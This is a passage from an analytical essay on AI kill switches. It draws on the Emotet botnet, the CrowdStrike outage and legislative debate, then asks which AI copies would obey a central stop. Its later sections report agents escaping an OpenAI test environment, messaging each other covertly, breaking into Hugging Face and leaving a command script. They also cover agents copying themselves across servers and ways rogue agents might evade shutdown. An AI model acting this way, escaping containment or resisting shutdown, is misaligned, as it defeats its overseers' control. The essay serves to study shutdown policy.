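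Few of the people behind Emotet had gone to jail. Ukrainian police said they had identified two citizens who kept the network's infrastructure running. Several reports mentioned arrests, but Bertram's account of the Ukrainian searches lists one suspect and two witnesses. Krebs on Security reported a widespread belief that the core group worked from Russia.

On the evening of 14 November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, TrickBot tried to download a file onto machines that the security company G DATA was using to track it. Cyber Daily's *Emotet* reports that G DATA's systems recognised the file as Emotet, and that its analysts suspected a mistake and checked by hand. New Emotet emails appeared the next day. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports only leftover messages from the old network in the weeks after the takedown, and then nothing new until that day.

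Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that TrickBot's servers were instructing infected computers to download and run a new version of Emotet, which had itself installed TrickBot for years. The police file had removed Emotet but not TrickBot, and the Justice Department had said that it would not remove other malware already on the machines. Emotet may therefore have returned partly through computers it had infected before, although no published count shows how many.

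The operators did not recover their old network. G DATA (2021) judged that the takedown had apparently destroyed it for good. NetSec.news reported that the operators were probably rebuilding from scratch, with at least 246 infected devices already serving as control servers. Researchers called the new botnet "Epoch 4" because it followed three earlier ones, according to Born City's *Emotet malware is back*. Its spam campaigns were smaller than the old ones at first, though Cisco Talos expected them to grow.

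Emotet's return is consistent with the claim that whoever holds the servers can stop the network, since the network stopped when the police held its servers. But it shows that stopping a network may not stop the people behind it. The people behind Emotet still had the skill to write it and friends with a working botnet, and they started again in less than ten months.

Whether an AI shutdown lasts depends largely on who else could restart the system. If a company shuts down a hosted model and nobody has stolen the weights, only the company can bring it back. It might face commercial pressure to do so, but a regulator would know whom to watch. If someone else has the weights, they could restart the model after the company's servers are shut down, as Emotet's operators restarted their network, but without having to rebuild the program.

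### Whether growth makes rogue agents easier to stop

An AI agent that ran its own copies without anyone's permission would have no provider to switch it off. Some people think such agents would still be stoppable, because a large operation is hard to hide. In an online debate, one participant said that rogue agents would have vast amounts of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation had ever had. Another replied that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. The same commenter thought it would be hard to stop the agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. This commenter conceded that an agent with decent, not exceptional, programming skill could probably survive on its own, but stood by the overall point.

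In a longer reply, one writer accepted that the world could limit the size of rogue operations but doubted that it could end them all. The agents could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each skilled enough to arrange its own security in its own way, so a mistake that exposed one cell would not expose the others. The writer noted that insurgent groups and hacker networks have proved very hard to eliminate, even when governments spend heavily on the task. The writer claimed only that agents of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, not that they could take over or rival legitimate companies.

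Two participants in the debate agreed that if tests showed an AI could not manage the security needed to avoid shutdown, this would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat as an independent agent. One of them added that such an AI could still cause serious problems through the access its developer gave it.

Emotet gives each side some support. Its size did attract attention. Team Cymru notes that law enforcement takes an interest in any threat once losses pass a certain level, and Emotet was costing American state and local governments up to $1 million per incident. But stopping it was harder than detecting it. Volunteers and companies were publicly tracking its first-tier servers before the takedown, and police still needed about two and a half years from the start of the German investigation to stop it.

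Emotet was also partly divided into cells. Its three botnets used separate sets of first-tier servers, but this gave them little protection because one gang controlled all three and police had entered its main servers. The cells in the longer reply would share no such servers, so police might have to repeat much of the Emotet investigation for each one. But the agents could not easily act together unless their cells communicated, and police might take over the channel they used. Conficker's author had already found a partial defence against such takeovers by making infected machines pass signed code directly to one another.

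## The CrowdStrike update and the view that a universal switch is itself a danger

Police could change what Emotet's machines ran because the botnet's update channel worked for whoever controlled it. Some people take this as a warning about any system that can stop software everywhere at once. They argue that if one party can halt every copy of a program, it can also do so by mistake, and so can an intruder who gets into its systems. A wider and faster channel is more useful in an emergency but does more harm when somebody misuses it. For AI, they worry that a switch able to shut off a model everywhere would endanger the hospitals, banks and power companies that had come to rely on that model.

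The standard example of a mistake is the file CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, which crashed millions of computers. Nobody had broken into the company, and it had not meant to stop any computers.

### Two ways of changing the same program

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program tries to read memory it isn't allowed to read, Windows closes that program. When code in the kernel does the same, Windows itself stops and shows a blue error screen. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. From the kernel, the sensor can detect processes starting and files changing across the whole system, and can block hostile ones. It also loads early enough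 in the computer's start-up to catch malware that loads early too.

CrowdStrike can change the sensor by releasing a new version with new code. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company tests each version, installs it on its own computers, gives it to early adopters and only then offers it to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

It can also send a content update, a small file of settings that tells the sensor which patterns of behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), published the day after the crashes, says that these files change several times a day as the company discovers new attack techniques. At the time, content updates did not go through the stages that a new sensor version did, and customers could not control when they arrived. Even customers that chose to run an older version of the sensor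 got the newest content.

CrowdStrike built content updates for speed, and they contain settings, not code, as the company stresses. The code that reads the settings runs in the kernel, though, so a bad setting can crash a computer as thoroughly as bad code can. The company had reasons to trust this file. It had tested the feature in March, it relied on an automatic check of each file before release, and four earlier releases for the feature had caused no trouble.

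### A list one item short

CrowdStrike had introduced the fault almost five months earlier, on 28 February 2024, when it released sensor version 7.11. This version added a feature for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor collected facts about the event and compared them with the patterns in content file 291. CrowdStrike's definition of the feature listed 21 fields to compare, but the code that collected the facts supplied only 20.

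The mismatch did no harm as long as the sensor did not read the 21st field. Every pattern in the company's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, which matches any value, so the sensor never needed to fetch the field. The four releases in March and April specified no value there either.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The automatic check passed the file because it compared it with a definition that listed 21 fields. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st item from a list of 20 and read whatever came next in memory. In the crash that CrowdStrike examined line by line, this was an invalid address. The code tested only whether the address was blank, so it followed the address and Windows crashed.

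Any of several simple precautions would have prevented the outage. CrowdStrike could have counted the fields when it built the sensor, tested the feature with a real value in every field, or made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It could also have loaded the new file on one working computer before sending it to the rest.

CrowdStrike's shorter summary says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which suggests that the file was at fault. The full analysis shows that the sensor had been faulty since its release and the file only exposed the fault. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the bug, so the case provides evidence about accidents but little about hijacking.

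### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The file crashed Windows computers that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and fetched the update in that time. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines or Windows computers with older sensors. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) confirms that computers switched off or disconnected throughout were also unaffected. The release came in mid-afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York, so American offices that had shut down their computers for the night probably avoided the crash.

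Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. At the 50,000 infections a day that Symantec estimated for Conficker, the worm would have needed 170 days to reach as many computers. Conficker had to break into each machine, while CrowdStrike already had a sensor installed that could receive the next file. This offers some encouragement to anyone who hopes to halt software quickly, because a vendor with a working channel to every copy can reach millions of them in little more than an hour, provided they are online.

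The damage was out of proportion to the share of computers affected because, as Microsoft noted, CrowdStrike's customers include many businesses that run critical services. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, reported nearly 7,000 cancelled flights and failures at hospitals, banks, factories, courthouses, television stations and emergency call centres. They expected the cost to "surely be in the billions of dollars", which would match the most expensive earlier cyberattacks. Their figure is an informed guess, because they wrote six days after the crashes, before anyone had added up the losses.

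### Why the channel could not carry the cure

The corrected file was available from 05:27, but many computers could not stay on long enough to download it. The faulty file was stored on the disk and the sensor loaded early in the start-up, so the next named pipe crashed the computer again. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart, which gave the computer another chance to download the corrected file before crashing. It suggested plugging in a network cable, because a computer gets online considerably faster that way than over Wi-Fi.

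If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. They might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. The administrator of a rented cloud server could detach its disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file there and put the disk back. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to apply the fix one computer at a time unless an administrator could automate it. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help.

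On 23 July CrowdStrike found a way to send a fix through its own channel after all. It added the faulty file to its list of known threats, so that the sensor on a crashing computer with a strong connection might block the file before the next crash. Meanwhile criminals were sending out malware disguised as recovery manuals and Falcon updates to target people looking for a repair.

By the evening of 24 July, more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online compared with the week before the crashes, and by 29 July about 99% were, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they overstate how many of the crashed computers were back. If half of the sensors had crashed, for example, 97% overall would mean 94% of the crashed ones were back online. Customers needed well over a week to repair the damage the file did in 78 minutes.

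A stop command could go wrong in the same way if it also disabled the program that listens for further commands, because its sender could not then withdraw it remotely. The police file for Emotet avoided this by staying in contact with police servers until the removal date. The provider of a hosted model faces less risk because its staff can restart the model. The risk is greater for AI agents whose programs run on customers' machines, particularly if those agents help to run the machines.

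### What CrowdStrike changed

To address the fault itself, CrowdStrike restricted the 21st field to wildcards at once, corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the list's length before reading it. The other changes affect how fast anybody can alter every copy, and most would slow a stop command as well as a bad update.

CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages. It tries a new file on a small group of computers, then releases it to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step to see whether anything breaks. Raghavan and Schneier give the example of releasing to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If CrowdStrike had done this on 19 July and noticed the crashes in the first group, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Because the protection comes from waiting, sending a stop command in the same stages would leave most copies of an AI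 running for longer, and skipping the stages would remove the protection.

Customers can also decide where and when content updates arrive. This limits the damage from a bad file, because cautious customers will let others install it first. But it also means CrowdStrike can no longer count on updating every customer's computers when it chooses. If an AI company's customers had the same control over its agents, the company could stop all the agents at once only with the customers' cooperation or through a separate emergency channel that overrode their settings, which is the kind of channel critics fear.

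Moving security software out of the kernel would reduce what a single file can do without slowing delivery. A faulty sensor running as an ordinary program would crash and leave the computer working, so the customer could still download the repair. In its analysis, CrowdStrike said it moves functions out of the kernel as new versions of Windows allow, and was working with Microsoft to move more. It also said that "significant work remains" before a robust security product could do without kernel code for at least some of its functions. In its guide to the incident, CrowdStrike said it knew of no plans by Microsoft to take kernel access away from security companies. If the move succeeds, a vendor's mistake will bring down a whole computer less easily, and the vendor, or anyone who takes over its update channel, will have less power to stop a computer on purpose.

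### Brittle systems and the market

Raghavan and Schneier blame the outage more on how companies buy and sell software than on a missing check. A firm that supplies computing infrastructure does best in the short term by embedding itself as deeply as possible in its customers' networks and employing as few staff as possible. Slow releases and spare systems cost money and bring no return until something fails. Customers make the same calculation about backups. When a failure comes, the supplier pays only a fraction of what it costs everyone else. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that "there will be a next CrowdStrike" because the market rewards firms that take the risk.

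They compare modern software to a house whose drywall, floors and light fittings come from different companies, any of which could bring the whole building down. If a business depends on n suppliers, and each has an independent chance p of stopping it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 suppliers at 1% each, the chance is 63%. One more supplier, such as the holder of an AI switch, raises it by less than half a percentage point. The switch would therefore add little risk for a single business, but it could matter a great deal for society, because the thousands of businesses that used the same model would all stop on the same day.

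One part of their argument now looks weaker. They said that a staged release of complex, critical software can take months to do properly, and that an executive would rationally skip it. CrowdStrike reported that it had added the stages to its system by 6 August, 18 days after the crashes. Its analysis does not include the wait between stages, but this can hardly be months for files that counter new attacks. At least for settings files, staged release seems to take much less time than they supposed. That makes CrowdStrike's failure to use it before July harder to excuse, and it fits their complaint that companies invest in resilience only after a disaster.

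Their remedy would let vendors keep their channels. They want companies to break their own systems deliberately and repeatedly, as Netflix does with Chaos Monkey, a tool that causes failures so that engineers learn to build systems that survive them. They think regulators should require this instead of a fixed list of tests, because nobody can list in advance all the ways complex software will fail. An AI provider could test a shutdown the same way, by regularly switching off a model for a few customers who had agreed to it. It would learn whether the switch worked and which customers had no backup. Their argument therefore counts more strongly against a switch that nobody ever uses than against one that people test every month.

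### The same danger as an argument against the AI Kill Switch Act

Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act emphasize this danger. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls the required switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. It cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed that chip in 1993 to encrypt calls while keeping a way in for the government, and a year later researchers found a flaw that let others abuse that way in. The piece argues that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so a law requiring a switch in the agents would add a point of failure to all of these systems.

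The piece acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the chip put secrecy at risk, while a kill switch threatens availability, meaning whether a system runs at all. The comparison is also limited because the company that hosts a model can already turn it off, with or without a law, and so could an intruder who gained control of its systems. Requiring the company to keep that ability adds little for an attacker to steal. The comparison fits better where a company would have to build a new route into software on its customers' own machines, like the one CrowdStrike had.

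Two lawyers and technologists make a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They imagine an AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a kill switch would not solve that problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and that lawmakers should instead require rigorous testing and secure design. Their scenario also supports the claim about new dangers, because an AI that can take over its company's servers may also take over the switch, and could then use it against systems that people need.

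In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are far more likely to misuse a mandatory switch than to stop an emergency with it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, where they might otherwise have competed on safety. The article describes a 2010 proposal for a government "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears about free speech and a single point of failure. Because the proposal never became law, it shows that people had these fears but not whether they were right. Thierer's main example, the slow growth of commercial drones in the United States, is about the cost of permits and involves no switch.

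The critics have a better example from an AI company. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order led in practice to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The switch worked, but an order aimed at some users stopped the models for everyone, just as a CrowdStrike file aimed at a few malicious named pipes stopped whole computers. Rozenshtein objects that the government has this power without a coherent law on when to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds the proposals for AI kill switches similarly unclear about who triggers the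 switch, what it turns off and when that is justified.

Both camps can also cite the outages of November 2026, which hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN and disrupted email, air travel and banking. The more an economy depends on a few shared systems, the more it needs a way to stop them when they go wrong, but the more it also loses each time someone stops them. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that the outages increased concern about institutions' exposure to cyberattacks and mass failures, while fears about rogue AI agents renewed calls for kill switches. The Trump administration says the incidents were not linked. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, warned that such outages, mostly harmless so far, could one day become a disaster.

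### Whether a stop command is like an untested update

Supporters of a switch can answer that a stop command would differ from CrowdStrike's file. Each content update contains something new that the receiving software has to interpret correctly. A stop command can be the same short message every time, with a single effect, and its sender can test it beforehand on every version of the software. Content updates also go out more often. At three a day, they come to more than a thousand a year, each with a chance of exposing a hidden fault, while a company might send a real emergency stop once in several years.

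The answer is correct but incomplete. The four content releases before July had also worked, yet they missed a fault in the sensor that any suitable message could have triggered. Software changes between tests of a stop command, so the command could run into a new fault that nobody has noticed. Sending stop commands less often reduces the number of accidents, but it also gives operators fewer chances to find out that the command no longer works.

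Testing does not help when a shutdown works perfectly but should not have been ordered. Airlines and hospitals suffered on 19 July because their computers were down, and the harm would have been much the same if CrowdStrike had shut the computers down on purpose with flawless code. For this reason, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of how companies would keep operating if the government ordered a shutdown of a model they use.

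Some switches can also be triggered by their own failure. For instance, a breakdown of OpenAI's Control Room would halt all the research jobs it covers. That is sensible inside one company, where a halted job loses some time. If the same rule governed a model used by thousands of hospitals, or chips that need regular permission to run, a fault in the control system would stop the model at every hospital, or stop all the chips.

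A switch that can slow or pause AI systems, or stop only some of them, is a better answer to this danger than one that can only shut everything down. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the kill switch bill in the House of Representatives, argued in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the country needs a kill switch before a disaster happens. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle or suspend a system as well as shut it down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Some commercial products are already selective. Axios reports that MuleSoft's switch can halt one request, session or agent, or a company's whole account in an emergency. Stopping a single agent by mistake risks little harm. However, the operator must know which agents are involved, which may be difficult when agents work together, as those that broke into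 Hugging Face did.

Stopping in stages has a price that releasing updates in stages usually does not, because a dangerous system keeps doing harm while the operator waits. Suppose that a fraction q of stop orders are mistakes, that a mistaken stop of everything costs C, and that stages would catch the mistake after a fraction f of users had lost the service. If the stages take T hours and a truly dangerous system does damage D in each of them, staging is worthwhile on average when:

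q × (1 − f) × C > (1 − q) × D × T

Suppose, using invented figures, that one shutdown order in ten is a mistake, a universal outage costs $5 billion, and sending orders out in stages takes 24 hours but catches a mistake at 1% of users. Staging then saves about $495 million per order on average, so it is worthwhile only if a dangerous system would do less than about $23 million of damage an hour. An AI agent defrauding customers might well do less than that. One copying itself to other people's computers would probably do more, because an hour's delay could let some copies spread to places where the switch can't stop them.

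## Which copies of an AI system would obey a central stop

Whether copies of an AI system would obey a central stop depends on where they run and who controls the computers there. Critics of a universal switch assume that the copies would obey, while people who argue from the Conficker botnet assume that they would not, and either can be right. The choice between stopping every copy at once and stopping in stages matters only if the copies would obey.

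| Arrangement | Who can cut it off | Who can change it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, or whoever rents it computers | The provider | The provider, if it knows where all its copies are |
| Agent on a user's machine that calls a hosted model | The model's provider, the user or the user's employer | The agent's maker, through updates, and the model's provider | The user or employer, one machine at a time |
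| Open-weight model on private hardware | The hardware's owner | The hardware's owner | Each owner, but only their own copy |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or police who find the machine | The thief | Police, if they find every copy |

### Hosted models

The closest software case to a hosted model is the Emotet botnet after police captured its control servers. With a hosted model, however, the provider holds the servers from the start, and users have no copy to clean up.

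The provider can also change the model for everyone. In 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o shared prompts that made it play "awakened" characters, and some people formed intense relationships with them. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, a LessWrong forum post, OpenAI ended this by training its models against supporting the characters, sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat interface despite protests. The post argues that this worked only because OpenAI controlled the hardware and weights and was willing to train against the characters, and because no other developer offered them a refuge.

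In June 2026, a US government order tested a full stop by leading Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, announced that its other models would stay available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June.

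Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it cut off access for all of them without touching their computers. No botnet takedown has come close to that. But Anthropic was willing to obey the order despite disagreeing with it, and the model was not trying to stay on. Anthropic also kept the weights during the suspension, so it could restore the model a day after the controls ended.

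The stop may not have removed the danger that prompted it. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including its own weaker ones and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and says they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension denied attackers little that they could not get from other models.

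Before bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, but also flags more harmless coding work. Every user got the change without installing anything, whereas Microsoft's patch against Conficker protected only the computers whose owners installed it.

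A provider's power to stop a model ends where somebody else runs the computers. Customers could also get Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic restored its own platforms before theirs. The US Defense Department's classified networks are further out of reach. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them. Anthropic was contesting the Pentagon's claim that it was a security risk as a supplier, so it had reason to stress how little it could interfere. If the filing is accurate, the Pentagon can stop those copies but Anthropic cannot. The copies are more like software installed on an isolated network than a hosted model, although nobody has published their weights.

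### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran in OpenAI's own test environment, so OpenAI could have ended their runs at any time. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI had tried to cut the environment off from the internet, but the agents got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

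OpenAI's incident report contains several points at which staff noticed something wrong:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they need not stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
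- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says that Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.
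- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI began stopping the agents because of a different intrusion, before it knew that they had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, eight days and 13 hours before the stop began. The alert came only five and a half hours before the stop, so even if OpenAI's 35-second Control Room had existed and staff had used it immediately, it would have shortened that period by less than 3%. Hugging Face, which had no power over the model, ended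 the intrusion six days before the stop by closing its own systems to the intruder.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". That fits July, when OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests, but on 27 June the responders had an alert, knew which test had caused it and chose to let the test run. OpenAI now tells responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next attack, because it is easy to design a monitor that would have caught an attack already studied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers,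 METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the only account of the decisions of 27 June and 19 July is OpenAI's own.

Stopping the model would not have undone everything the agents had set up. They had installed a script on some of Hugging Face's servers. It fetched a command file every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, ran any new commands and uploaded the results. The agents had in effect built a small botnet, with the dataset as its command-and-control server. If OpenAI had ended the test while the scripts were running, the scripts would have kept checking for commands, and anyone able to write to the dataset could have supplied them. The agents also left signing keys and credential-forging code in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents from a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

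OpenAI then had trouble finding all its own copies. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The table's condition for removing a hosted model is that the provider knows where all its copies are, and this was hard to meet even inside one company.

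### Agents that call a hosted model

An agent that runs on a user's computer but calls a hosted model resembles a botnet with one central server, because it gets no further instructions if the provider stops answering. In that respect the provider has more power over the agent than CrowdStrike has over its security sensor, which keeps using its last settings when it cannot reach the company. But the agent's owner can often switch it to another company's model, whereas an infected machine normally accepts orders only from the botnet's operators.

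After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying the tool with models because it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a cut-off on 12 November, 76 days later, and described this as the longest notice the contract provided. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI extended the deadline and then, on 2 December, signed a new agreement with stronger protections. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, said it would keep supporting models from several companies, so a cut-off would have removed OpenAI's models without disabling the tool. OpenAI gave the long notice in a business dispute, so it is a poor guide to how fast the company would act in an emergency.

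The user's employer may hold a more reliable switch, because it controls the computer. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* explains that an authorised administrator at the customer's organisation triggers CrowdStrike's new switch. The switch first acts at a gateway, a checkpoint for the agents' traffic, and CrowdStrike says it will soon act on the computer itself. Each organisation stops its own agents, so stopping one kind of agent everywhere would take many separate decisions. Agents on machines without such a product would keep running.

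An order to stop does not prove that an agent has stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost their access and stopped all activity. It recommends drilling teams of agents together, because METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly separate agents joined the Hugging Face attack.

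The owner loses control if the agent sets up a copy of itself on another machine. *Personality Self-Replicators*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026 by the user eggsyntax, argues that such copying is much easier than stealing a model. The post discusses OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a few text files, about 50 KB in all, that describe its character and aims. To copy itself, the agent rents a server, installs OpenClaw and uploads these files, while the model stays with its provider.

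An agent's files, including its notes and history, might total 1 MB, while the weights of a large model take up about 1 TB. On a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the agent's files would take about a second to send and the weights more than nine days. A copy set up on its owner's instructions does no harm by itself. The post is about unsupervised copies, which could pay for their servers through honest work, donations or scams. Over time, the copies best at surviving would become more common.

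It considers four main ways to shut such agents down:

- Hosting firms can switch off the server. This works if the agent is in plain view on an ordinary host, and fails if it hides on the dark web or runs across a distributed network that no single company controls.
- Model providers can refuse to answer the agent. It can then move to another provider or an open-weight model, or split its requests into pieces that look harmless.
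- Banks and payment companies can cut off its money. They can block a credit card easily, but an agent using cryptocurrency tokens might move to new ones faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. The post is unsure how hard it would be to kill a token.
- Defenders can attack flaws in the agent's software. Hackers found many in OpenClaw, but its developers patch them quickly.

All four require first noticing the agent, which is harder. An agent that does no conspicuous harm looks like any other web application that calls a model. According to the post, shutting such agents down could range from simple to very difficult, and the danger they pose is comparable to that of computer viruses and much less than that of a model stealing its own weights.

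The second route is the nearest thing to a central stop, but it works well only while useful agents need a model from one of a few companies. eggsyntax thought in March that only the most sophisticated models could run such an agent for long, but expected open-weight models to catch up. Until then, to escape a stop by one company, the agent would have to behave the same way on another company's model. The LessWrong experiment tested this with an "awakened" character taken from Reddit. The experimenters trained GPT-4o to support the character, then had it specify, with help from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, conversations for training its successor. They used 50 of these conversations to train both a fresh copy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta.

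The original then had to pick its own answer out of each pair. With the character's prompt in place, it was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o copy and 52% against Llama, where guessing would score 50%. But an ordinary GPT-4o given the same prompt and no training fooled the original in 78% of pairs, so the test is little evidence of how much the training carried over. When the researchers removed the prompt, Llama's preference for the character was only slightly higher than before training. Most of Llama's resemblance to the character seems to have come from the prompt, which is consistent with eggsyntax's argument. However, the researchers did all the technical work, and they had legitimate access to the training tools.

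### Open-weight models on private hardware

Once somebody downloads an open-weight model, its maker is in a weaker position than the group that fought Conficker. That group could at least see where the infected machines were, because they contacted its sinkhole servers. Downloaded weights don't contact a server for orders or updates, so the maker has no list of users. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

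The comparison with a worm also overstates the difficulty in one way, because a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it and cannot spread by itself, whereas Conficker infected new machines for years without orders. But the owners of infected computers did not want the worm, while most people who download a model want to use it. A campaign to delete the copies would have to persuade or compel these users.

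Some users of open-weight models are companies with a public address. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had published with open weights. Cursor told congressional committees that it would explore phasing such models out because of the political risk. Moonshot can neither order nor prevent that. The committees' report also proposes banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and contracts. A government could stop much of a model's commercial use this way, since large companies obey the law and lose customers if they don't. A ban would do little about a private copy whose owner ignores it and does not advertise the copy.

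### Stolen weights

A thief who has a model's weights can restart it, as Emotet's operators restarted their network, but unlike them needs only suitable hardware. If the provider turns off its service and cancels every user's account, the stolen copy is unaffected.

The law helps the provider of a stolen model more than it helps the maker of an open-weight model, because everyone who holds a stolen copy does so illegally. If investigators traced the copy to a rented server, the hosting company would have good reason to shut the server down, much as network operators helped block Emotet's servers. But someone would first have to discover the theft and find the server, and the thief might have made another copy by then.

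The provider therefore has its best chance to act before the weights leave. A terabyte is a lot of data to move unnoticed, and eggsyntax mentions that some companies have added safeguards against weight theft. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the weights of the model family involved into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make later theft harder, but they could not recall a copy that had already been taken.

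Smaller models are easier to move, and some AI agents can now copy themselves to other computers. Tokenfeed's *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast* describes a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. An agent running on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, broke into computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India. It left a working copy of itself and its weights in each country, taking about 50 minutes per hop. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 54 GB, roughly a twentieth of the size of the large model in eggsyntax's example. Each copy had its own weights, so switching off the first computer alone would not have stopped the others. Palisade found that the success rate in such tests had risen from 6% to 81% in a year, though the agent's targets were test machines and real ones may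 be better defended.

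## Whether stopped software comes back or adapts

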